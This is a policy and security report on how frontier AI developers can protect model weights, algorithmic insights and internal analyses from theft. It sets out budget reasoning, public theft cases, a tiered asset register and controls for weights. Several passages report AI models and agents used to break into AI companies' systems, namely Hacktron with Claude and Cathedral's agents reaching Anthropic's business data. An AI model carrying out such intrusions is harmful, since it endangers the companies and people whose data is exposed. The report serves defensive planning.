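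Another worry is that a thief will enter through the least protected system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a mismatch in which a company secures its product well and its trade secrets badly. An audit limited to the product would miss the risks to some of the most important assets. But one standard for weights, insights and analyses would still leave a thief other ways in, such as the payroll system or a supplier. Unless the company protects everything it owns at the highest level, it needs strong barriers between its systems. Once it has them, it can safely protect some systems less than others.

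A stronger objection to sorting comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who decline to match particular controls to particular types of insight because one insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe may be code in a repository, a document on a shared drive and knowledge in its inventors' heads. If a developer classed the recipe as "code" and protected only the repository, a thief could still steal the document or get an inventor to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make each of their levels a full set of measures, covering computers, buildings and people.

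This is a good argument against choosing controls by type, but it doesn't justify giving every asset the same level, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't use it that way. They expect each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive and to protect them at a matching level. Their example of a developer with its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 depends on such a judgement.

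The two positions are compatible. A developer can choose the level by sensitivity, then apply that level's whole set of measures to every form the asset takes. But protection against insiders starts only at ISL3, so a developer that combines WSL4 with ISL2 accepts that a disgruntled researcher can probably leave with its techniques. The imaginary developer might well find this unacceptable for the month-two trick, which cuts the cost of training by a third.

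### Minimums and ceilings

Distinguishing a uniform minimum from a uniform ceiling resolves much of the disagreement. A minimum requires at least a certain level of protection for every asset and lets the developer do more for some. A ceiling gives no asset more protection than any other, so the weights get the same treatment as a slide deck. The argument about underspending applies only to the ceiling. The EU's second draft was closer to a minimum, since it encouraged companies to go beyond level 3 if they expected attacks by states.

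A minimum can still be too high. In the example, suppose the developer must spend at least 10 on each asset. The best split is then 52 for the weights, 28 for the insights and 10 for the analyses. If the analyses reveal nothing, the rule raises the expected loss from 27.1 to 32.1. If they reveal half the insights' value and the developer has not noticed, it lowers the loss from 57.1 to 50.3, almost as good as the best possible split. The minimum is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of such an unnoticed link is above about 42 per cent. A minimum of 30, which amounts to an even split, would protect against the same mistake but raise the expected loss far more if the analyses reveal nothing.

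A real minimum would probably cost less than this, because basic defences protect several assets at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the measures for weights and insights largely overlap at level 1, and that many of the additions at level 2 are cheap for the security they bring. A developer has little reason not to apply these measures to all three kinds of asset. Level 3 is harder to justify as a minimum for everything, because its formal classification, staff monitoring and ban on using personal devices for AI research are sensible for an important technique but excessive for a table of middling scores.

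A uniform standard can be risk-based if it sets a modest minimum for all assets and requires more for those whose theft would do more harm. A single fixed level is much harder to defend, because it would be right only if another dollar of security saved the same amount on every asset, or if sorting the assets cost more than it saved.

### Which asset to protect first

Above the minimum, a developer still has to decide which assets to secure first. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to secure their algorithmic secrets at once, because he thought they were already developing the breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the weights worth stealing did not yet exist. By AGI he meant AI able to do the work of human researchers. He estimated that having the American secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He thought weights had to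 be secure by the time AGI arrived, and he wanted that work to start immediately too, because it would take years and require new hardware and redesigned data centres.

He based his order on timing. He considered AGI a real possibility in 2027, so on his schedule the protection of weights is now almost due.

Brundage would invest most heavily in protecting weights. They are huge, few people need direct access to them, and a company can build something like a vault around them, with narrow channels for questions and answers. He suspects that protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would cost too much. He also argues that those secrets are valuable only to someone with the computing hardware to use them, and that governments can control hardware to some extent. He still calls for "normal security" across the company and thinks some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting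 for a time.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that a developer should in principle protect every stage of a model, including its data and architecture, but that the finished weights are likely to be the most immediate target.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the security of algorithmic insights is probably more neglected than that of weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected rankings from more than twenty leaders and experts that fit this view. The ten most important areas include special hardware to protect weights, code and data while a chip is using them, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights, but none is specifically about insights. The experts may have overlooked insights, or they may have seen fewer large projects that would help.

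Both sides could be right, because the next dollar is sometimes better spent on a less valuable asset. If the developer in the example had already spent 57 on its weights and nothing on its insights, another unit would save 3 if spent on the insights but only 0.58 if spent on the weights. The insights would still be the better choice even if spending on them were half as effective.

The main disagreement is whether a company can protect insights at a tolerable cost. Aschenbrenner thinks it can, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly do not. Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at a leading company had broad access to its insights, and assumed that 0.5 per cent of such staff were leaking to a foreign power, roughly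 the rate of spies among important staff on the Manhattan Project. If each person is an independent risk, the chance of at least one spy is over 99 per cent among 1,000 people, 63 per cent among 200 and 18 per cent among 40. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends heavily on his estimate of "dozens". A company has a reasonable chance of keeping a breakthrough secret if only 40 people know it. If 1,000 people need to know, the company should expect the secret to leak and spend the money on protecting its weights instead.

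Even a developer that cares most about its insights has to secure its weights at the same time, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques that went into them. This is one reason RAND's insight levels build on its weight levels, so that ISL4 includes the measures for WSL4. A developer can sensibly hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, but not the reverse.

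## What has been stolen or targeted so far

The budget example in the previous section assumed that weights, insights and analyses each had a 20 per cent chance of being stolen per year without protection. The public cases are too few to measure the actual rate, but they are the best evidence of what people try to take from AI companies and how. Most of the known targets were documents, messages and conversations, and several suspects were employees.

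### Employees

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he stole information about the hardware and software Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip blueprints. He began in 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The original indictment said he first pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, less than two weeks before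 he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September. By October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding was appealing and the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him.

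The judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should worry other developers, because it worked for about a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. At 300 words a page, Ding took about 50,000 words a month, some 300 times the rate Dean thought sufficient to steal a company's most important algorithmic secrets. A company whose monitoring misses staff copying 50,000 words a month, as Google's did, will not notice 170. Chip blueprints are not quite algorithmic insights in RAND's sense, but they are also design know-how that an employee can carry off as documents.

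The second case has not reached trial. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days. Cameras elsewhere in the office had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, and the FBI says it showed him entering and checking behind the television.

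Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. A judge granted him $1 million bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

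Meetings in that room often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's technical progress, so a recording could have captured both algorithmic insights and internal analyses. OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but that statement does not cover conversations in the room. Preventing such a recording depends on securing the room itself, and encrypting the weights or watching for large downloads would not have helped.

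### Lawsuits between AI companies

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it.

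These suits are much weaker evidence of theft than Ding's conviction. A complaint gives only one side's account, and a company losing staff to a competitor has a commercial reason to sue. Still, every developer faces the risk they describe, because researchers change jobs often and remember what they learned. The suits also show how hard such a claim is to prove when no file was taken. If the imaginary developer's researcher left for a rival and explained the month-two trick from memory, the developer would have no download log to show a court.

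### Outsiders

In the clearest public case of an outsider stealing insights, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed them, the New York Times reported in July 2024. OpenAI's controls on who could read technical discussions failed, but the hacker did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models, either because the controls there worked or because the hacker never tried to get in. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

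Security researchers carried out two break-ins in the autumn of 2026. In September a small Indian firm called Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that the model was Claude and that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme.

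In October the startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and workplace chat messages on Slack, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated news summary.

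Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty scheme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

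Both accounts can be largely true. Notes and messages in a sales or personnel system may contain nothing technical, and Anthropic's barrier between those systems and its models seems to have worked. But the 2023 hacker took OpenAI's designs from a similar kind of record, staff messages. Cathedral's result also adds to what Sperisen and colleagues found in hacking exercises without defenders, because Anthropic's defenders noticed part of the attack and the agents still got in. Cathedral's staff are professionals, though, so the incident provides little evidence of what a novice could do.

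Weights have also leaked after developers shared copies outside the company. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's servers. In both cases the weak point was the developer's control over copies held by others, as it is with on-premises installations.

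### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers. In *distillation*, it sends the model very many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale. The companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

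Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells. The developer has to check who opens accounts and monitor how customers use the model, and both are difficult. A company that wanted ten million answers could open 20,000 accounts and ask 500 questions from each, and no single account would look unusual.

Distillation can make the theft of weights less worrying, depending on the model and the thief. A rival that can already copy much of a public model by training on its answers gains less by stealing the weights. A criminal who wants to remove the model's safeguards still needs the weights. Until the imaginary developer offers access to its new model, a rival who wants it has to steal it, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't send questions to.

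### How secure the leading developers are

The state of a company's defences, like past incidents, is evidence of how likely theft is. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to one account of the article, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale for model weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Another account places both below level 3 (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

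Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, since outsiders cannot see every defence and may also miss weaknesses. Reuters could not verify the report. However, Anthropic's own documents support the reviewers' main point. In a risk report in August, it said that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer met that standard. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a 2025 report on data centres also concluded that AI companies could not stop states from stealing weights.

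If the reviews are right, two of the leading developers might not have met the level 3 minimum in the EU code's third draft, let alone the level 4 that Google DeepMind recommends for models that could automate AI research. The reviews did not rate the protection of insights, but a company that does not meet WSL3 also does not meet ISL3, the lowest insight level that covers insiders.

### The incidents by asset

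| Asset | Incident | Who | Route and result | Control tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Meta, 2023 | Unknown | Posted a model that Meta had shared with researchers | Control of outside copies |
| Weights | Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Leaked a compressed copy | Control of outside copies |
| Insights | OpenAI, 2023 | Outside hacker | Took design details from staff discussions | Access to internal messages |
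| Design know-how close to insights | Google, 2022–23 | Engineer convicted of theft | Uploaded over 2,000 pages to a personal account | Monitoring of staff copying |
| Confidential technical files (alleged) | xAI, 2025 | Departing engineer | Copied files before joining a rival | Monitoring of departing staff |
| Insights and analyses (alleged) | OpenAI, September 2026 | Engineer who has pleaded not guilty | Hid a recorder in a conference room | Room access and searches for devices |
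| Business records | Anthropic, October 2026 | Cathedral | Reached notes, pay details and messages through suppliers' software | Outside software and intrusion detection |
| No particular asset | OpenAI, September 2026 | Hacktron | Broke in with Claude's help | Outer defences |
| Capability, through answers | Four US developers' models, warning of September 2026 | Six companies based in China, according to US agencies | Questioned the models on a vast scale | Account checks and usage monitoring |

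The table shows that several routes work in practice, and that insights and analyses are exposed in places where a weights file would never be, such as chat systems and meeting rooms. None of the incidents targeted internal analyses alone, but a thief who reads staff messages or records a meeting can pick up test results as well as techniques.

The table cannot show how often each asset is stolen, because it omits thefts that nobody detected and thefts that companies kept quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year. Court cases also overrepresent employees who leave behind files, logs or a physical device. Prosecutors have no such evidence when a researcher describes a technique over dinner, and competent intelligence services try not to leave any.

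The public cases are little help in checking Dean's assumed rate of spying, which is equivalent to five people among 1,000 at a single company. The table lists one convicted insider and one awaiting trial over about four years, and the court that convicted the first did not accept that he was working for a state. The number of prosecutions would look much the same whether Dean guessed far too high or companies catch almost none of their spies.

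The same problem affects weights. Suppose five leading developers each went four years, or 20 company-years in total, without any publicly known theft of weights from their own servers. If every theft became public, the annual risk for each company would probably be below 14 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing no thefts would be only 0.86^20, or about 5 per cent. If only one theft in four became public, the annual risk could be as high as about 56 per cent. A developer therefore cannot conclude that theft of its weights is unlikely just because nobody has reported one.

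## Rating each asset and assigning it a tier

The public record of thefts is too thin to show how likely anyone is to steal a particular secret. A developer does know a good deal about the secrets themselves, though, including who could use each one and roughly how long it will stay useful. It can turn that knowledge into a rating in seven steps:

1. List the assets.
2. Describe the harm if an outsider reads each asset, or if someone alters it.
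3. Name the likely thief.
4. Judge what that thief could do with the asset.
5. Estimate the asset's *shelf life*, the time it keeps its value to a thief before the developer publishes it, something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.
6. Assign a *tier*, a sensitivity class that fixes the minimum controls for every asset in it.
7. Record the reason for the tier and a date for reviewing it.

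Existing schemes help with parts of the rating process. A NIST standard grades harm, RAND's report on insights supplies questions to ask about a technique, and a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force sets levels of trust for staff. None of them ranks a weights file against a slide deck, so the developer has to combine them itself.

### Listing the assets

The list should have one entry for each secret, rather than one for each file. A training recipe may exist in several forms, for example, but a leak of any copy does the same harm. A large company also can't rate every document separately. NIST avoids that problem by rating *information types*, such as medical, financial or investigative information.

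Asset types have to be narrow. A type called "evaluation results" would include both a table of exam scores and transcripts in which the model helps with a pathogen, and no single tier would suit both. "Weights", "insights" and "analyses" are too broad for the same reason. As a rough test, a type is narrow enough if the developer would be about equally alarmed to lose any item in it.

### Grading the harm

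NIST published its standard, FIPS 199, in 2004 for unclassified federal information. Private companies in critical infrastructure may use it too, and the method would work for an AI developer. Its three grades of harm are fairly concrete:

- **Low:** the organisation can still do its main work, though noticeably less well, and any damage, financial loss or injury is minor.
- **Moderate:** the organisation works significantly less well or suffers significant losses, but nobody dies or suffers a life-threatening injury.
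- **High:** the organisation can no longer do some of its main work, or it suffers major losses, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

Each type of information gets one grade for a loss of confidentiality, one for integrity and one for availability. Together they form its *security category* (SC). For its best model, the imaginary developer might write:

SC frontier checkpoint = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

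Theft could give a criminal a dangerous model, and tampering could plant hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people will use. Losing one snapshot would set training back by some days, but earlier snapshots would survive.

Keeping the three grades separate is useful because they can differ widely. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose sensor readings would do no harm if outsiders saw them, but great harm if someone altered them or cut them off. A benchmark table due out next week is a milder case. A leak would do little harm because the table will soon be public, but a false score could mislead customers and regulators, so the table needs protection against tampering but very little against disclosure.

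Some schemes give each asset a single grade. ANSSI's *Sensitive Data and Processing* (2025), a guide from the French national cybersecurity agency, suggests rating impacts on a four-step scale and using the worst one to classify data as low-sensitivity, sensitive or highly sensitive. A single grade is quicker to assign, but a developer that included tampering among the impacts would end up restricting who could read the benchmark table, for no benefit. More usefully, the guide also recommends one scale for the whole organisation. Otherwise, a sales team might call the loss of a large customer "critical" while the safety team reserved the word for mass casualties.

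FIPS 199 is too coarse to produce tiers on its own. Its top grade covers both a single death and a pandemic, so many of the assets a developer worries about would receive it. Because the grades leave out likelihood, NIST expects organisations to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities. It also lets agencies add their own labels. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Data Security Levels*, which run from 0 to 5+, factor likelihood into the label itself. An AI developer can usually say who would want an asset and how hard they would try, which is enough to separate assets whose loss would do similar harm.

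The grade is only a starting point for choosing controls, as Radack (2004) explained in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* when NIST introduced the scheme. An agency then adjusts the controls for specific threats, costs and local conditions, and documents its reasons for each adjustment.

A footnote in the standard requires organisations to protect "system information", such as password files and encryption keys, as strictly as the most sensitive data on the system. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's list of unpatched security flaws. The list may have no value in itself, but an attacker can use it to reach everything else.

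### What a thief could do with the asset

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without doing any research, but their value falls as other models reach the same performance. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million to match after one year and $12.5 million after two, even if hardware got no cheaper.

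An insight is worth more to a thief with a larger training budget. The month-two trick would save $100 million a year for a rival that spends $300 million a year on training, but only $20,000 for a university group that spends $60,000. A criminal gang that doesn't train models could only sell it.

A thief who stole the techniques of the Chinese company DeepSeek would have struggled to repeat its results without comparable hardware or staff. DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while using far less computing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to better algorithms. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

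Internal analyses are useful to thieves in different ways. Forecasts help rivals plan. A transcript of a dangerous-capability test may contain harmful instructions that a thief can use without having the model. A security finding helps a thief steal other assets.

For each asset, the developer should name the strongest attacker likely to try to steal it. A state is unlikely to mount a $10 million OC4 operation for a secret worth $2 million, although it may take a minor secret while pursuing a major one. The developer should also count employees as potential thieves of almost anything they can read, because so many of the known cases involve them.

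### The properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties that help a developer decide which insights to protect. Four affect how hard an insight is to defend, and two affect how much it is worth to a thief.

| Property | Question to ask | Mainly affects | The month-two trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much does a thief have to take away? | Defence | Two sentences |
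| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Defence | Everyone who plans training runs |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | Defence | Code, notes, messages and memory |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it from the product? | Defence | Probably not |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | Value | Yes, on most language models |
| Shelf life | How long will it give an advantage? | Value | Perhaps a year |

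Some properties of a technique affect both how much it is worth protecting and how hard it is to protect. A technique that outsiders can detect in a product is hard to defend but also less worth defending, because rivals can copy it without stealing anything. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, became public knowledge in roughly this way. A technique that transfers easily is more valuable but tends to spread to more teams inside the company, which makes it harder to guard.

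Shelf life is the hardest property to estimate, because it depends on what rivals are doing in private. Suppose five rivals each have a 3 per cent chance per month of finding a technique independently. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 per cent. If one does, the developer loses its advantage over that rival but might keep it over the other four.

Another rough measure of the month-two trick's value is how long the field as a whole would take to make the same gain. Training with a third less computing is 1.5 times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every eight months on average, the field gains that much in a little under five months. Unless a new method makes the trick obsolete, it may stay useful for longer, since its owner can combine it with whatever else the field discovers.

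Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Attention, the core mechanism of the transformers behind modern language models, was among the most valuable insights in the field's history, yet participants in their workshop thought somebody could have leaked it in a conversation at a party. A complete training pipeline can also be valuable, but it can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. The finding is plausible because an idea doesn't need to be long to be valuable. However, it is a judgement based on examples and the views of 20 experts, not a measurement across many insights.

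An insight's sensitivity rating should therefore not be lowered because the insight is hard to defend. If the developer marked the month-two trick as less sensitive because it is hard to keep secret, anyone reading the register would think that losing it mattered little. It is better to record the sensitivity honestly and note the difficulty beside it. The developer may still decide that full protection costs too much, but it will know what risk it has accepted.

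### Levels for people

A developer also has to decide which employees may handle its most sensitive assets. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 with members from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach RAND's security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

The draft mostly makes one distinction among assets. A company designates the models that pass its chosen capability thresholds as "covered models", which need level 5 protection. The draft's list of critical assets also includes research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to copy a model.

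The scheme's graded levels apply to jobs. The company gives every position one of five *sensitivity levels*, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever the job changes significantly.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
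|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form, modelled on the one for US government clearances | A standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also accepting two-person approval for some actions, and giving notice of travel |
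| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

At higher levels, monitoring is more intensive and the company repeats its checks slightly more often, every 13 months at SenL-5 compared with every 18 months at SenL-1. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be good enough against the strongest states, because companies lack the government's sources of information and legal powers.

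A contributor who posts as luiscosio has described the scheme as labelling assets, including weights, training data and evaluation sets, and tying each label to controls. The published draft instead assigns levels to jobs and leaves the detailed definitions to a separate framework document. Under the draft's wording, a researcher who knows the entire training recipe but can't access the weights or critical infrastructure might get a modest level, even though such research is on the list of critical assets. A developer can avoid this by basing each job's level on the most sensitive asset of any kind that the job involves.

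### A register of eight assets

The imaginary developer uses three tiers. *Basic* protection should stop opportunistic professionals (OC2), *Restricted* protection should stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), and *Critical* protection should stop standard state-level operations (OC4). The company may not meet these targets yet. It has no tier for OC5 because Thiergart and colleagues describe level 5 as mainly for protecting a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and this developer is not close to that.

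It assigns the tiers by a simple rule based on the harm that disclosure would do:

- If the harm is low, the asset is Basic.
- If the harm is moderate, the asset is Restricted.
- If the harm is high, the asset is Critical when a state-level operation is likely to go after it, and otherwise Restricted.

An asset that would be dangerous if altered gets extra protection against tampering, but its tier stays the same. The rule rates each asset separately and does not address what happens when several assets share a system.

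| Asset | Harm if disclosed / altered | Likely thief and use | Shelf life | Tier and target | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier checkpoint (weights) | High / high | A state or criminals, who could run it at once without safeguards | A year | Critical, OC4 | Every six months |
| Research checkpoint weaker than public models (weights) | Low / low | A hobbyist, who would do better with a free download | None | Basic, OC2 | In a year |
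| Full training recipe (insight) | High / high | A state or rival with a large cluster, for every later model | One to two years | Critical, OC4 | Every six months |
| Small inference trick (insight) | Low / low | A rival, to run its models more cheaply | Three months | Basic, OC2 | In three months |
| Scaling-law fit (analysis, possibly also insight) | Moderate / moderate | A rival, to plan its training and predict the developer's next model | Nine months | Restricted, OC3 | When the next model is trained |
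| Benchmark table due out next week (analysis) | Low / moderate | A journalist or rival, for a few days' notice | One week | Basic, OC2 | On publication |
| Dangerous-capability transcripts (analysis) | High / high | An insider or terrorist group, for help with a weapon | Many years | Restricted, OC3 | Every six months |
| Unpatched security findings (analysis) | High / moderate | Anyone trying to reach the checkpoint, including states | Three weeks | Critical, OC4 | Weekly until fixed |

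The checkpoint and the recipe are Critical for different reasons. A state could use a stolen checkpoint the same day. It would need months and a large cluster to benefit from the recipe, but could then use it for several generations of models. The recipe's bulk gives it some protection, but its most valuable parts may be short enough to explain in a conversation, so those parts also need to be rated Critical.

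The security findings fill only a few pages and will be worthless in three weeks. Until then they could lead a spy to the checkpoint, so they are as sensitive as the checkpoint. Their short shelf life affects the review date but doesn't change the tier. When an asset's value is purely commercial, a short shelf life does reduce the harm. For example, the inference trick cuts the cost of running a model by a tenth, so a rival that spends $100 million a year on this would save $10 million a year. If the trick becomes common knowledge in three months, stealing it now would gain the rival only about $2.5 million.

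The scaling-law fit is Restricted because it would help a rival but contains nothing revolutionary. It would be Critical if it contained an unpublished discovery as important as the 2022 "Chinchilla" results, because its loss would then do high harm. Those results changed how companies divided their computing between larger models and more training data.

The research checkpoint is in the Basic tier on the assumption that nobody can work out the recipe from it. The developer should test that assumption first if it used its newest techniques to train the checkpoint.

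The transcripts are probably the most debatable entry. Based on potential harm alone, they belong in the same tier as the frontier checkpoint, since their misuse could kill people. The developer put them one tier lower because it thought the most likely thieves were insiders and terrorists, both in OC3, and that a state determined to build a biological weapon would already have its own scientists. But a state with a weapons programme and too few biologists might well think the transcripts were worth an operation to steal, and a developer that considered this likely should make them Critical.

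Assets of the same kind end up in different tiers. Critical and Basic each contain one set of weights, one insight and one analysis. If the developer had sorted by kind instead, with weights in Critical, insights in Restricted and analyses in Basic, only the frontier checkpoint and the benchmark table would have ended up in the right tier. The recipe, the scaling-law fit, the transcripts and the security findings would have had too little protection, and the research checkpoint and the inference trick too much. However, these eight assets include several awkward cases, and a real inventory, with far more routine test results and minor tricks, would probably show fewer mismatches.

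### Changing one assumption

The inference trick is Basic because it only makes models cheaper to run. A researcher might later discover that it also improves models' answers, and that with the trick, a model anyone can download can complete steps in virology that it previously couldn't.

The harm from disclosure rises from low to high, because people could die. More groups are also likely to try to steal the trick. A small group with one rented machine could now use it, a danger Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see in cheap methods of getting more out of public models. States would want it too, since it would improve any model they already had. The trick therefore moves up two tiers, from Basic to Critical, although its asset type, length and location haven't changed.

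After the move, the developer might have to keep the trick out of its products for a while as well as restrict the notes, because outsiders can sometimes work out an inference method from a product's speed and answers.

People are more likely to notice that an asset needs a new tier if the developer recorded the reason for the original one. If the register contains "Basic, because it lowers running costs and does not make models more capable", the researcher can see at once that her discovery invalidates the reason, and she doesn't have to wait three months for the review. She would have no reason to think that her discovery affects security if the entry were only "inference trick, Basic".

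## Controls for unreleased weights

The imaginary developer placed its frontier checkpoint in the Critical tier, so it has to defend the file against a standard operation by a leading state. Weights are the easiest of its secrets to defend this strongly, because the file is large and slow to copy, the developer can keep it on a few servers, and very few people need to open it. RAND contrasted weights with a model's architecture, a much smaller piece of information that many researchers need to know and an engineer could memorize.

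The developer can therefore concentrate on a few machines and the connections to them, as long as it knows where every copy of the weights is.

### Tracking and storing copies

A registry records where each copy of the weights is and who is responsible for it. It doesn't block theft, but it helps a developer keep track of the copies researchers make as they set up experiments. A developer can't guard a copy it has forgotten. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A thief who finds such a copy can steal the weights without getting past the controls on the original.

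RAND's level 2 requires developers to keep weights on servers. The developer must either block copies that break its rules or regularly search its network for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that keeping weights off laptops eliminates whole categories of attack on staff devices, and that insights can't be protected this way.

Level 3 requires the developer to store the weights centrally, in a small number of managed locations, on machines reserved for work at least as sensitive. Researchers can no longer make their own copies. If the developer needs a full copy for a new data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

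### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting the weights in storage prevents a thief who steals a disk or breaks into the storage system from reading them, and encrypting them in transit protects them from someone who taps the connection between two data centres. Neither helps if the thief has the key, so RAND's level 2 requires a separate key management system.

A chip can't normally run a model while its weights are encrypted. To keep readable copies off disks and out of backups, the developer can decrypt the weights only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. But an attacker who has taken over the machine can still read its memory.

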